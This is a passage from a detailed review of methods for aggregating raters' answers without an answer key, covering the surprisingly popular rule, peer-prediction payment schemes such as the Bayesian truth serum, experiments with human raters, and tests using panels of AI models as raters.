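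The totals are close, but the two methods often disagreed. The rule was wrong on 39 of the 168 games that the majority got right, and right on 41 of the 88 games on which the majority was wrong or tied. When the rule departed from the majority, it was right only about half the time.

Some of these reversals depended on tiny differences. Before one game, 22% of the raters picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the raters predicted, on average, that 20% would. The rule therefore chose the Browns, against 78% of the raters, and the Steelers won. In a group of at most 33, each vote is worth at least three percentage points, so the rule would have chosen the Steelers if the Browns had received one vote fewer.

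*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further preregistered studies. In the first, 205 psychology students predicted football games. In the second, 309 Mechanical Turk workers predicted races in the 2018 US elections. In the third, 111 people, recruited mostly from online forums for basketball fans and sports bettors, predicted professional basketball games. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with the best method for each group in bold.

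| Events | Raters | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9 | **55.6** | 51.4 |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a knowledge quiz | 59.0 | 59.7 | **60.2** |
| 110 elections | All workers | 79.1 | 79.6 | **80.0** |
| 110 elections | Self-rated experts | **77.3** | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| 110 elections | Best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6 | 80.0 | **82.7** |
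| 465 basketball games | All participants, mostly knowledgeable | 65.9 | 65.5 | **67.3** |

The rule narrowly came first in all three groups whose knowledge was tested. Across those groups, it was right on 534 of 791 events and the majority vote was right on 521.5, so the rule made 4.6% fewer errors. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They moved the planned significance tests for the election study to a supplement because the tests were so unlikely to detect a difference.

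The definition of an expert also shifted. So many workers got a perfect score on the politics quiz that the "top fifth" included more than a third of the sample. In the basketball study, the planned expert groups were too small to analyse, so the main result uses everyone. These participants knew the sport, averaging 12.6 out of 19 on a quiz, compared with 3.4 for students.

Self-rated expertise was a poor guide. Among the 32 workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got six fewer races right than a majority vote. This casts doubt on how Lee and colleagues selected their football raters, although they had few other options once the season was over.

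In all three studies, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, whose statistical models used data from outside the pool of raters, did better than every method of combining the raters' answers. Its models were right on 62.0% of the football games, 86.4% of the elections and 68.2% of the basketball games.

### Probabilities and quantities

Martinie and colleagues tested meta-probability weighting, which gives more weight to raters whose own probability is far from the average they expect from other raters. They took 500 true-or-false statements from school science worksheets, 100 at each of five levels of difficulty. After they excluded 41 Mechanical Turk workers who admitted cheating, 459 remained. Each judged 100 statements, so about 92 people judged each statement.

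Martinie and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 100 by subtracting 100 times its average squared error from 100. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 75. Their method, including the step that pushes probabilities away from 50%, beat the simple average by 6.6 points (95% interval 5.6 to 7.6) and minimal pivoting by 4.2 (3.4 to 5.0). Pushing the other two methods' probabilities away from 50% in the same way reduced these leads only to 6.2 and 3.4 points. When the researchers instead fitted the size of the push to each of those methods, using the answers to the other questions, the leads were 5.8 and 3.2 points.

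The gain from weighting depended on how hard the statements were. On the easiest, from the first two years of school, weighting was no better than a simple average that had also been pushed away from 50%. On the hardest, from the last two years, it was about 9 points better. This fits the theory, because nearly everyone is an expert on easy questions, so there is no expert minority to identify.

Martinie and colleagues then applied the method to an existing set of college basketball forecasts. They found no significant difference between meta-probability weighting, minimal pivoting and the simple average. They suggest that the pool contained no experts, which is plausible. But they reached this explanation after seeing the result, and the same explanation could be given for almost any failure unless somebody tests the raters' knowledge separately.

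*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* reports that its confidence-based version of the surprisingly popular rule outperformed the original across 500 problems. People who were right more often on similar questions also had more influence on the result, which is direct evidence that meta-predictions can identify knowledgeable raters without an answer key.

*Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* reports that knowledge-weighted averaging estimated quantities better than existing methods in simulations and in data from several experiments. The surprising overshoot rule, which uses the raters' predictions to choose one of their estimates, did best against its rivals when the pool of raters was moderate or large and the raters disagreed strongly.

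These results are less independent than the number of papers suggests, because tests of several of the rules use the same two collections, the science statements and 89 people's answers about state capitals. Good results on both show only that a rule works on school science and American geography.

### Rankings

Hosseini and colleagues tested their method for rankings on 60 questions in which people ordered four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. To keep the difficulty similar within each subject, they always chose options six places apart in a list of the top 50. Twenty people answered each question in each of the six formats.

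On the 45 questions not used to fit its settings, their rule beat a range of conventional voting rules that ignore predictions. It did significantly better than chance even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses. This is possible because the information comes from comparing the two.

The raters had little reason to try hard, because Hosseini and colleagues paid them 50 cents for finishing, another 50 cents for remembering which option they had put first in the last question, and nothing for accuracy. The method may therefore do better with more careful raters. But each question received only 20 answers, and the settings came from the same three subjects as the test questions, so the study does not show how well those settings would work on other subjects.

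### Comparisons across methods

Zhang and colleagues compared several rules on the state-capital answers from 89 people. Their own rule, which picks the answer of the group that better predicts the pool's average, was wrong on 2 of the 50 statements, while majority voting was wrong on about half. The results for the other rules are ambiguous because the paper lists seven error counts for six methods. If the counts otherwise follow the order of the methods, the surprisingly popular rule made 5 or 7 errors, minimal pivoting 3 or 7, and knowledge-weighted averaging 3 or 15. All of these beat both majority voting and always answering "no", which gives 17 errors. On the 500 science statements, they found that their rule did about as well as the other advanced methods.

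They also checked the assumption behind the rule. When a rater's prediction of the average was 10 percentage points further from the truth, the rater was about 8 points more likely to have the answer wrong. The analysis adjusted for differences between people and between questions, so the pattern is not simply due to clever raters or easy questions. It also held for capitals that most people get right.

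In a further experiment, about 800 people estimated the probability that each statement about a capital was true, received a hint and estimated again. Their estimates improved more when the hint named the side that had predicted others better than when it named the majority's choice or the more confident side. Zhang and colleagues gave another group the same hints about the better predictors' side but presented them as coin tosses, and this group improved less. People therefore seem to accept skill at predicting others as a reason to believe someone, which matters if an organiser has to justify a verdict that most raters reject.

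A much larger comparison gives reason for caution about any aggregation method. For *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) invited 129 research teams to submit ways of combining forecasts, then tested all 516 submissions on six months of forecasts by 1,182 people about economics, politics, climate and sport. Some algorithms significantly beat the mean and the median, most clearly in politics and climate. But no feature consistently explained which algorithms did well, with the main exception that those using past outcomes, usually to measure forecasters' earlier errors, were more accurate in politics and climate. The teams were overconfident about their own submissions.

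This test covered forecast aggregation in general, so it does not refute the results for meta-predictions on factual questions. It suggests that an organiser who has some gold items should use them to measure raters' accuracy, even when also collecting predictions. It also shows how often a method that worked in one study fails in another.

### How often the rules overturn a correct majority

An organiser needs to know how many wrong majority verdicts a rule corrects and how many right ones it overturns. Few studies report both numbers, but the results above allow some estimates. On the state capital questions, a rule that made two errors can have overturned at most two correct majorities.

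| Rule and test | Correct majorities overturned | Wrong majorities corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular, trivia | 0 of about 37 | 6 of about 43 |
| Surprisingly popular, capitals (89 people) | At most 7 of about 26 | At least 16 of about 24 |
| Side that predicts others better, capitals (89 people) | At most 2 of about 26 | At least 21 of about 24 |
| Surprisingly popular, NFL games | 39 of 168 | 41 of 88, including ties |

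Whether a rule helps therefore depends on how often the majority is wrong. In the NFL data, the rule overturned 23% of correct majorities and corrected 47% of wrong ones. At those rates, it breaks even when the majority is wrong on about a third of the items, which is roughly how often it was wrong there. If the majority were wrong on only 100 of 1,000 items, the rule would fix 47 errors and create 209 new ones, raising the number of errors from 100 to 262.

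A much better rule can also do harm when the majority is usually right. If both errors made by Zhang and colleagues' rule came from overturning correct majorities, it overturned nearly 8% of them. At that rate, it would be less accurate than a simple vote wherever the majority is wrong less than about 7% of the time, even if it corrected every wrong majority.

The favourable results come from question sets in which the majority is wrong unusually often. Prelec and colleagues deliberately balanced their trivia questions this way, and the capitals questions all name the most tempting city. In few ordinary sets of items is the majority wrong so often. An organiser should first use gold items to find out how often the majority is wrong, and then apply the rule only to the kinds of item where this is common.

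### When to expect a gain

How well the rules perform depends most on the type of question. They do well on questions like the one about Philadelphia, where some raters know both the fact and why people often get it wrong. They do less well on sport, where anyone who bets on an underdog expects to be outvoted, whether they have noticed an injury that others missed or simply like the team. In these cases, being in an expected minority is poor evidence of knowledge.

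Expertise in the pool helps if the organiser tests for it. In Rutchick and colleagues' study, the surprisingly popular rule got 111 football games right with the full sample of 121 to 161 students a week. It got 130 right with the 46 students who scored best on football knowledge, of whom 27 to 37 made predictions each week. Most of that improvement came from choosing better raters, since a majority vote also rose from 116.5 to 127.5, but the rule went from the worst of the three methods to the best. Experts are not always necessary, because the students who judged state capitals had no special training in geography.

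There is less evidence about the number of raters. The main gains on factual questions came from pools of roughly 30 to 90, and the football results show that more than 100 poorly informed raters can do worse than 30 good ones. In small pools, an organiser should not reverse a large majority because of a gap that amounts to only one or two votes. Prelec and colleagues' simulations of ideal raters support this, since a 90% majority was right about 90% of the time, while a 55% majority did little better than chance.

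The organiser can also try the prediction question on a few items first and drop it if most of the average predictions are close to 50%, as they were in the trivia study.

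## Paying raters for honest answers when there is no answer key

The rules in the last three sections work only if raters say what they believe and think about how others will answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why raters may do neither. Forming an opinion takes effort but benefits other people. At Slashdot, a news site where users earn points for rating comments, staff sometimes saw ratings arrive faster than anyone could have read the comments. Raters may also hold back a negative opinion to be nice, to avoid retaliation or to look good.

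Payment can only change how carefully raters look and whether they report what they find. A rater who sincerely believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania is neither lazy nor lying, and paying them will not teach them that the capital is Harrisburg. Payment still matters for shared misconceptions, because the raters who know better have the most reason to keep quiet.

An organiser with enough gold items can pay raters for correct answers. Without them, a rater's pay has to depend on what other raters report. Peer prediction schemes set that pay by scoring the statistical relation between reports. They are designed to produce a truthful equilibrium, in which no rater gains by lying if the others report honestly.

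### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme pays a rater for giving the same answer as another rater, chosen at random. In the Philadelphia example, someone who knows the correct answer is "no" expects 71% of raters to say "yes". If each match pays $1, this person expects to earn 71 cents by saying "yes" and 29 cents by saying "no", so they earn more by hiding what they know. Raters who wrongly believe the answer is "yes" expect to earn 86 cents by saying so. Everyone therefore says "yes" and earns the dollar, and the organiser receives a unanimous wrong answer.

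This can happen without any misconception. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so paying for agreement would reward the buyer for concealing the bad experience. Paying for agreement encourages honesty only if all raters expect their own answer to be the most common one, and an informed minority does not expect that.

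One repair is to pay more for agreeing on a rare answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe a scheme by Faltings and colleagues that divides the reward for a match by how often raters give that answer. If raters say "yes" to five sixths of questions about large cities, a match on "yes" pays $1.20 and a match on "no" pays $6. The informed rater then expects $1.71 for "no" and 86 cents for "yes", while the mistaken rater expects $1.03 for "yes" and 86 cents for "no", so both do best by being honest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) states the weaker condition this needs, called self-prediction. Holding an opinion must raise a rater's estimate of how common it is by a larger factor than it raises the estimate for any other opinion. If all the raters agreed to say "no", however, they would all earn $6.

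### Scoring the prediction behind a report

Miller and his co-authors designed the first scheme called peer prediction. Raters report only their own opinion. From each report, the organiser calculates how likely another rater, the reference rater, is to give each possible answer, then scores this prediction against the reference rater's actual report. The score must come from a proper scoring rule, under which raters do best, on average, when the prediction matches their real beliefs. One such rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the reference rater's answer.

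In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. Someone who has a bad experience can work out by Bayes' rule that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good one. After a good experience, the figure is 71%. The organiser makes the same calculation and pays as follows:

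| Rater's report | Score if the reference rater reports "good" | Score if the reference rater reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Bad" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

A buyer who had a bad experience expects a payment of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for claiming it was good. The honest report pays more even though the reference rater is more likely to answer "good". The organiser can add a constant to the payments so that no rater has to pay.

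Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium whenever different experiences lead to different beliefs about the reference rater, which is true of almost any set of probabilities. They also prove that multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes examining the item worthwhile. The multiplier can be uncomfortably large. In the example, a rater who reports "good" without looking expects a score of −0.656, and one who looks and reports honestly expects −0.632. If looking takes effort worth 10 cents, each point must be worth more than $4. The payment for a single report of "good" could then vary by about $3.75 depending on what one other person said, which raters may well find unfair.

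The scheme also requires the designer to know how common each kind of item is and how raters respond to each. For a shared misconception, this nearly amounts to knowing the answer. A designer who knew that 95% of people say "yes" when a city like Philadelphia is the capital, and 67% when it is not, could work out the answer from the vote.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a scheme that gets the missing information from the raters themselves. The Bayesian truth serum asks each rater for an answer and a meta-prediction. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula for the part of the payment that depends on the answer, the information score:

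ln (actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 30% of raters choose one of two answers, and everyone predicted that 20% would. Each of those raters earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70% gave an answer that was predicted to get 80%, so they each earn ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The minority is paid more because its answer was more common than predicted. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same comparison to choose an answer.

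A second score rewards accurate meta-predictions. If xₖ is the actual share for answer k and yₖ the share a rater predicted, that rater earns

Σₖ xₖ ln(yₖ/xₖ)

This score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In the example, everyone loses about 0.03, which is also the average information score, so the pool's total is zero. Weaver and Prelec therefore describe the serum as a zero-sum contest. A single prediction of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, so the organiser should set a minimum prediction, such as 1%.

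The Philadelphia model from the section on the surprisingly popular rule shows what the serum does to each kind of rater. These are the information scores in a large pool where everybody else is honest:

| | Saying "no" | Saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by a rater who believes "no" | **+0.32** | −0.14 |
| Expected by a rater who believes "yes" | −0.55 | **+0.01** |
| Actual score, since Philadelphia is not the capital | +0.62 | −0.19 |

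The informed rater expects to be outvoted but still expects to earn more by saying "no". Raters who hold an opinion predict that it is more common than other raters do, so each should expect the pool as a whole to underestimate how many raters share their answer.

The mistaken rater also expects to score best by being honest, and so reports a false belief. The score turns out to be negative, but the rater could not have known that without knowing the truth. Weaver and Prelec compare this to a school test, where a pupil can give a wrong answer without meaning to. The serum gives the organiser an honest record of who believes what, but the organiser still needs a rule to find the right answer in it.

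A high score does not prove that an answer is true either. In the earlier conspiracy theory example, the believers would score about 0.5. The protection fails for an expert who thinks that colleagues overestimate how many people know the answer. That expert expects the correct answer to be rarer than colleagues predict, and so expects to lose money by giving it.

The designer doesn't need to know in advance how common each answer is. But the theorem that honesty is an equilibrium requires much the same conditions as the theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule, including a common prior and a very large pool of raters. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions, since people with the same opinion make quite different predictions.

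Witkowski and Parkes later designed a version that works with as few as three raters. As Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe it, the organiser takes a second rater's prediction of the "yes" share and moves it up if the first rater says "yes" and down by the same amount if the first rater says "no". A prediction of 60%, for example, becomes 100% or 20%. The first rater's pay depends on how well the adjusted figure predicts a third rater's answer. A first rater with evidence for "yes" would have raised the second rater's prediction if they could, so they prefer the upward move.

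### Comparing answers across many questions

Multi-task schemes don't need meta-predictions, and they require the designer to know much less. Raters answer several similar questions, and when scoring one question, the scheme uses answers to the others to estimate how often two raters would agree by chance.

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the first such payment scheme in 2013, for questions with two possible answers. A rater gains a point if their answer matches another rater's on the same question, and loses a point if their answers to two different questions match. Suppose two honest raters each approve 60% of AI-written proofs and agree on 80% of those they both check. Their answers on different proofs would match 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time, so each earns an average of 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 points per proof. If both approve everything without reading, their answers always match on different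 proofs as well as on the same one, so the points they gain and lose cancel out.

According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), by Shnayder and colleagues, no equilibrium in this scheme pays raters more than the truthful one, provided any two raters' opinions are positively correlated. Raters would earn the same if they all swapped "correct" and "wrong" throughout, but an organiser would probably notice.

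Shnayder and colleagues extend the idea to more than two answers in a scheme called correlated agreement, which also pays for pairs of different answers that tend to occur together. Suppose one rater calls 35% of the proofs "wrong" and another calls 30% "partly right". By chance, this pair would occur on 10.5% of proofs. If it occurs on 12%, the scheme counts it as agreement. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that the organiser needs to know only which pairs are positively correlated, not how strongly. No equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking. But if two answers are correlated with the others in the same way, raters lose nothing by treating them as one. In another version, the organiser estimates the correlations from raters' reports on many questions, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

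*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck that allows any pattern of dependence between raters. The scheme pays two raters according to the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much one rater's answers reveal about the other's. A rater who garbles or discards what they know can only lower this measure.

All these schemes protect an informed minority less well than the truth serum does. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, the average payoff from an answer is the chance that the other rater gives it on this question, minus how often the other rater gives it elsewhere. Suppose a rater finds a subtle error in a proof and thinks that 70% of colleagues will miss it. If colleagues approve 60% of proofs in general, saying "correct" earns 0.70 − 0.60, or 0.10, and saying "wrong" loses 0.10, so the rater does better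 by hiding the error. Reporting it would earn more only if colleagues approved more than 70% of all proofs.

This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that a rater's own verdict is all they know about an item. A rater who understands why others will go wrong knows more than that. Suppose the 70% who miss the error predict that 10% of raters will say "wrong", while the 30% who find it predict 30%. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 14%, and each rater who reports the error earns about 0.77 under the truth serum.

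| Scheme | What raters report | What the designer must know | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | One answer | How common each kind of item is, and how raters respond to it | Honesty is an equilibrium |
| Bayesian truth serum | One answer and a meta-prediction | Nothing about how common the answers are | Honesty is an equilibrium in a large pool |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Answers to several two-option questions | That raters' opinions are positively correlated | Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium |
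| Correlated agreement | Answers to several questions | Which pairs of answers go together, or enough data to estimate it | No equilibrium pays more than honesty |
| Mutual information | Answers to many questions | No particular pattern of dependence | Garbling one's answers never pays |

### Equilibria that reveal nothing

A truthful equilibrium means only that honesty maximizes a rater's expected payment when the others are honest. If the others ignore the item, a rater gains nothing by looking at it. Every peer-prediction scheme therefore also has uninformative equilibria. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) add, in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, that the truthful equilibrium is typically not the one that pays raters the most.

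Miller and colleagues' example has this problem. If every buyer reports "good" regardless of experience, each earns −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest. In the truth serum, raters could all answer by flipping a coin and predict that 50% of raters will give each answer. Every answer then scores zero, so nobody gains by changing. Honest raters also average zero, because the contest is zero-sum, but they have spent effort on their answers.

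Multi-task schemes address this by making raters earn nothing for blind approval or random answers, but something for honest ones. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that these schemes depend on an unrealistic assumption, that raters can see nothing about an item except the quality the organiser cares about. A student marking an essay can also see its length, formatting and grammatical errors, which take little effort to observe and are the same for every student.

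When raters choose the better of two AI-written answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays them their rate of agreement on the same pair minus their rate of agreement on different pairs. Careful readers who agree 80% of the time and choose each position equally often earn 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.30. If everyone chooses the longer answer, they always agree on the same pair and agree half the time on different pairs. They then earn 0.50 for a few seconds' work, more than they would earn by reading. Raters could also choose by a property that has nothing to do with quality, as long as they all used the same one.

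The general proof starts with any two kinds of information that a scheme could induce raters to report honestly. One kind pays at least as much as the other, and there could be items on which that kind is a surface feature and the other is quality. Raters then do at least as well by reporting the surface feature. If judging quality takes effort and seeing the feature does not, they do strictly better, even when the two kinds pay the same. The result covers every scheme that bases pay only on reports and works without knowledge of how the information is distributed.

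The theorem shows only that such items can exist. If the surface feature is hard to agree on, raters may still earn more by being honest. But they can reach the bad equilibrium without conspiring, if each suspects that the others are judging by length. The organiser would then see the same data as from raters who sincerely think that longer answers are better, so a payment scheme could produce the kind of shared bias it was meant to expose. As a remedy, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose comparing some reports with trusted evaluations.

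*Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, by Shnayder and Parkes, simulated several payment schemes on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. It looked at whether raters could coordinate on features that take little effort to judge, and at how much payments vary by chance, because raters can't easily learn from a payment that is mostly noise.

### A game in which honesty was free

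We cannot tell from theory which equilibrium people will choose. To find out, Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, ran a game played by 1,988 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the game's story, a group of children visit a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be one where 20% of the sweets are M&M's or one where 70% are, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown cannot check, and pays according to what the players say.

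Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. Players could see a summary of the others' earlier claims but could not talk to each other. Each player's bonus was their average reward per round. The researchers tried four peer-prediction payments, each with a truthful equilibrium, and a flat payment for people who played alone.

| Payment per round | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
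|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears | About 46% on "M&M's" | 5% |
| $1.50 for matching on either | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Most for agreeing with exactly two of the three others | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | None |
| $0.15 if all four agree, against an average of $0.50 for honesty | Under 2% on "M&M's" | None |

Two thirds of the players were honest in every round when they received a flat payment of $0.90, compared with about 15% under the first peer-prediction payment. The players who coordinated were right about the incentives, since the average reward under that peer-prediction payment was $1.13, while the expected reward if everyone had been honest was $0.91.

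The last two payments removed the temptation to give a uniform answer, but that was not enough to get players to settle on honesty in any game. Under the third payment, more than half the players used a strategy close to random choice, perhaps because they could not work out what the payment rewarded.

The experiment is a hard test of these schemes in one respect, because looking at the sweet took no effort and honesty was already the easiest option. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may suit tasks where an honest answer takes more work than a strategic one. Unlike the rest, the flat-pay players played alone and saw nobody else's claims, which may explain some of the difference in honesty. Raters who work separately and never see one another's answers would find it harder to coordinate than the players who saw each other's claims.

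### Catching people who claim to know too much

The evidence for the truth serum is more favourable. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised on lists where a third of the items did not exist. Anyone who claimed to recognise those items was bluffing, careless or mistaken. In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. The researchers told some of them that a scoring method would reward honesty and that the top-scoring third would get $25. Others had a random one-in-three chance of $25. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

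In the second experiment, 117 students judged 60 items and saw their earnings after each one. The truth-serum groups received 1.5 times their information score, and the extra payment for claiming recognition rose to 25 cents. The table shows the percentage of items that students claimed to recognise.

| | No special incentive | Paid to claim recognition | Truth serum | Truth serum and paid to claim |
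|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real items, first experiment | 58 | 71 | 57 | 57 |
| Fake items, first experiment | 20 | 42 | 14 | 14 |
| Real items, second experiment | 58 | 77 | 54 | 56 |
| Fake items, second experiment | 24 | 55 | 13 | 16 |

The serum cut false claims and left true ones almost unchanged, even when people could earn money by bluffing. In the first experiment, raters paid by the serum scored an average of −0.99 for claiming to know a fake item and +0.34 for admitting that they did not know it, although the formula used no information about which items were fake.

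People may have responded to the promise that honesty would pay rather than to the scores. Weaver and Prelec therefore gave 27 people the payments from the second experiment without explaining them or asking for honesty. These people claimed 19% of the fake items, fewer than the students without special incentives but more than those who had received an explanation. They also made fewer false claims as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the payments. They claimed 62% of the real items, slightly more than either of the other groups.

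The payment removed much of the bluffing in the second experiment but did not correct sincere mistakes, which is the most informative result for shared misconceptions. Three of the 20 fake items kept high recognition rates under the serum, essentially the same as without it: the grammatical term "interjunction" (54%) and the films *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* (43%) and *School for Dogs* (36%). No other fake item reached 20%. All three closely resemble something real, such as "interjection" or *Hotel for Dogs*, so people probably believed they knew them.

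How well the serum works also depends on how many people bluff. In the first experiment, the researchers paid one group for claiming to recognise items and did not pay them by the serum. In that group, claiming to recognise a fake item would have scored +0.23, because so many people bluffed and so few expected it that the false answer was surprisingly common. An organiser who introduces the serum where lying is already widespread could end up paying people to lie.

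### Surveys without known answers

When Gao and colleagues ran their sweets game, they knew of only one earlier experiment designed to evaluate such incentives. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities to ask whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 replied. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay individuals. Instead, they told one group that a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were, as measured by the truth serum. They told the control group only that there would be a donation.

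Admissions of stopping data collection early, after finding the desired result, rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as one predicted from the start rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. Only these two differences passed the study's correction for testing ten practices. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, which could be chance. The effect tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if the incentive overcame embarrassment. But nobody knows the true rates, so the study can show only that people admitted to more. It also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of telling respondents that dishonesty would cost a charity money.

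Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to separate these parts in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022). They asked 706 people in the UK to rate seven statements, on subjects such as torture, free choice and moral responsibility, from 1 to 7. One group received the truth-serum instructions, made predictions alongside their answers and could win £1 for a score in the top third. A second group could win the same bonus for unspecified "quality", a third made the predictions without a bonus, and a fourth received only the basic fee.

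The truth-serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the basic group's on any of the seven statements, although one difference narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.007006, where the limit was 0.007). An earlier study by Schoenegger had found differences on four of the seven. The main test found a few differences between the serum group and the other two groups, but it treated one group's answers as a fixed standard. A test that allowed for chance in both groups found no significant differences at all.

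This conflicts with Weaver and Prelec less than it may seem. Their participants had a reason to bluff, and the fake items revealed whether they did. People gain little by misreporting their views on determinism in an anonymous survey, so the payment may have had no dishonesty to remove. The determinism study also could not rule out small effects.

Schoenegger and Verheyen cite several studies that did find an effect, including a large one on Mechanical Turk by Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown list a 2014 study by Faltings and colleagues among those in which people reported truthfully. That study was about using payments to counter anchoring bias (the pull of a figure people have just seen). *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* compared 14 ways of motivating online workers,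 from personal appeals to the truth serum, and found that financial incentives worked better than motivational ones.

Forecasting also lacks an answer key when a question will not resolve for decades. Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring forecasters against one another. Such a score can reward effort, because a forecaster who studies the question will usually be better at predicting what other careful forecasters will say. But if the score rewards closeness to the others' forecasts, someone who believes the others have all overlooked the same fact scores higher by giving the figure they expect from the others than by giving the one they believe is right.

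An organiser considering any of these payments should first find out whether raters are being lazy or dishonest. The organiser can pay one group by the scheme and another a flat fee, then compare their answers on gold items. If both groups take the same care and make the same mistakes, the mistakes are probably sincere, and a flat fee will do less harm than a complicated incentive.

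## Using a panel of AI models as raters

An AI panel uses several AI models, or several samples of one model, as raters. These raters need no payment and can predict one another's answers as easily as they give their own, so an organiser could apply the prediction-based rules on a scale that would be too expensive with people. So far this has not worked. When researchers asked AI models for meta-predictions, the surprisingly popular rule did about as well as a majority vote or slightly worse. Some other ways of combining AI models' answers have done better.

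### Five models and five rules

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), also presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, reports the broadest test. Five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters (Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B) answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (whether a scenario makes sense) and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training). They also answered 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Every question had two possible answers.

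Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model for a confidence rating and for its estimate of the percentage of language models that would answer "yes". They then compared the accuracy of five rules with that of a single sample. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the higher temperature, calculated separately for each model and then averaged.

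| Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by predicted popularity | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 20 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| BoolQ | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Com2Sense (four models) | 64 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 50 |
| Predict-the-Future | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 50 |

No rule gave a consistent gain, even with all five models' samples pooled for 125 votes per question. With 100 questions, the margins of error are about 8 to 10 points either way, so the test could have missed small improvements.

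The Com2Sense figures are hard to believe. GPT-oss-20B was right in 62.5% of its samples, but its majority answer was right on only 39% of the questions. For both to be true, the samples must have been closely divided on many of the questions that the majority got wrong. The most common answer should then have changed often between the two temperatures, but it changed in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark. A scoring error seems more likely, so the surprisingly popular rule's small lead over majority voting on Com2Sense is weak evidence for the rule.

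The rule and the majority vote give such similar results partly because of how the rule handles unanimous answers. If all 25 of a model's samples are "yes", the actual share is 100%, so the rule picks "yes" whenever the average predicted share is lower than that. Raising the temperature produced little disagreement among the samples. Across all four benchmarks, it changed a model's most common answer in 2.9% of cases.

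Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried the rule in reverse on HLE, choosing the answer that was less popular than predicted. This was right on 28 of the 35 questions (80%). They write in an appendix that the ordinary rule produced large gains on HLE, but their own results contradict this.

The 80% doesn't justify reversing the rule. When a question has two answers, reversing any rule that is right 20% of the time gives 80%, and reversing each model's majority vote would have given 81% on average. HLE excludes questions that leading models answered correctly when it was built, so it consists of questions that models tend to get wrong. On BoolQ, reversing the surprisingly popular rule would have reduced its accuracy from 74% to 26%. Without gold items, an organiser can't tell whether reversing the rule would help or hurt.

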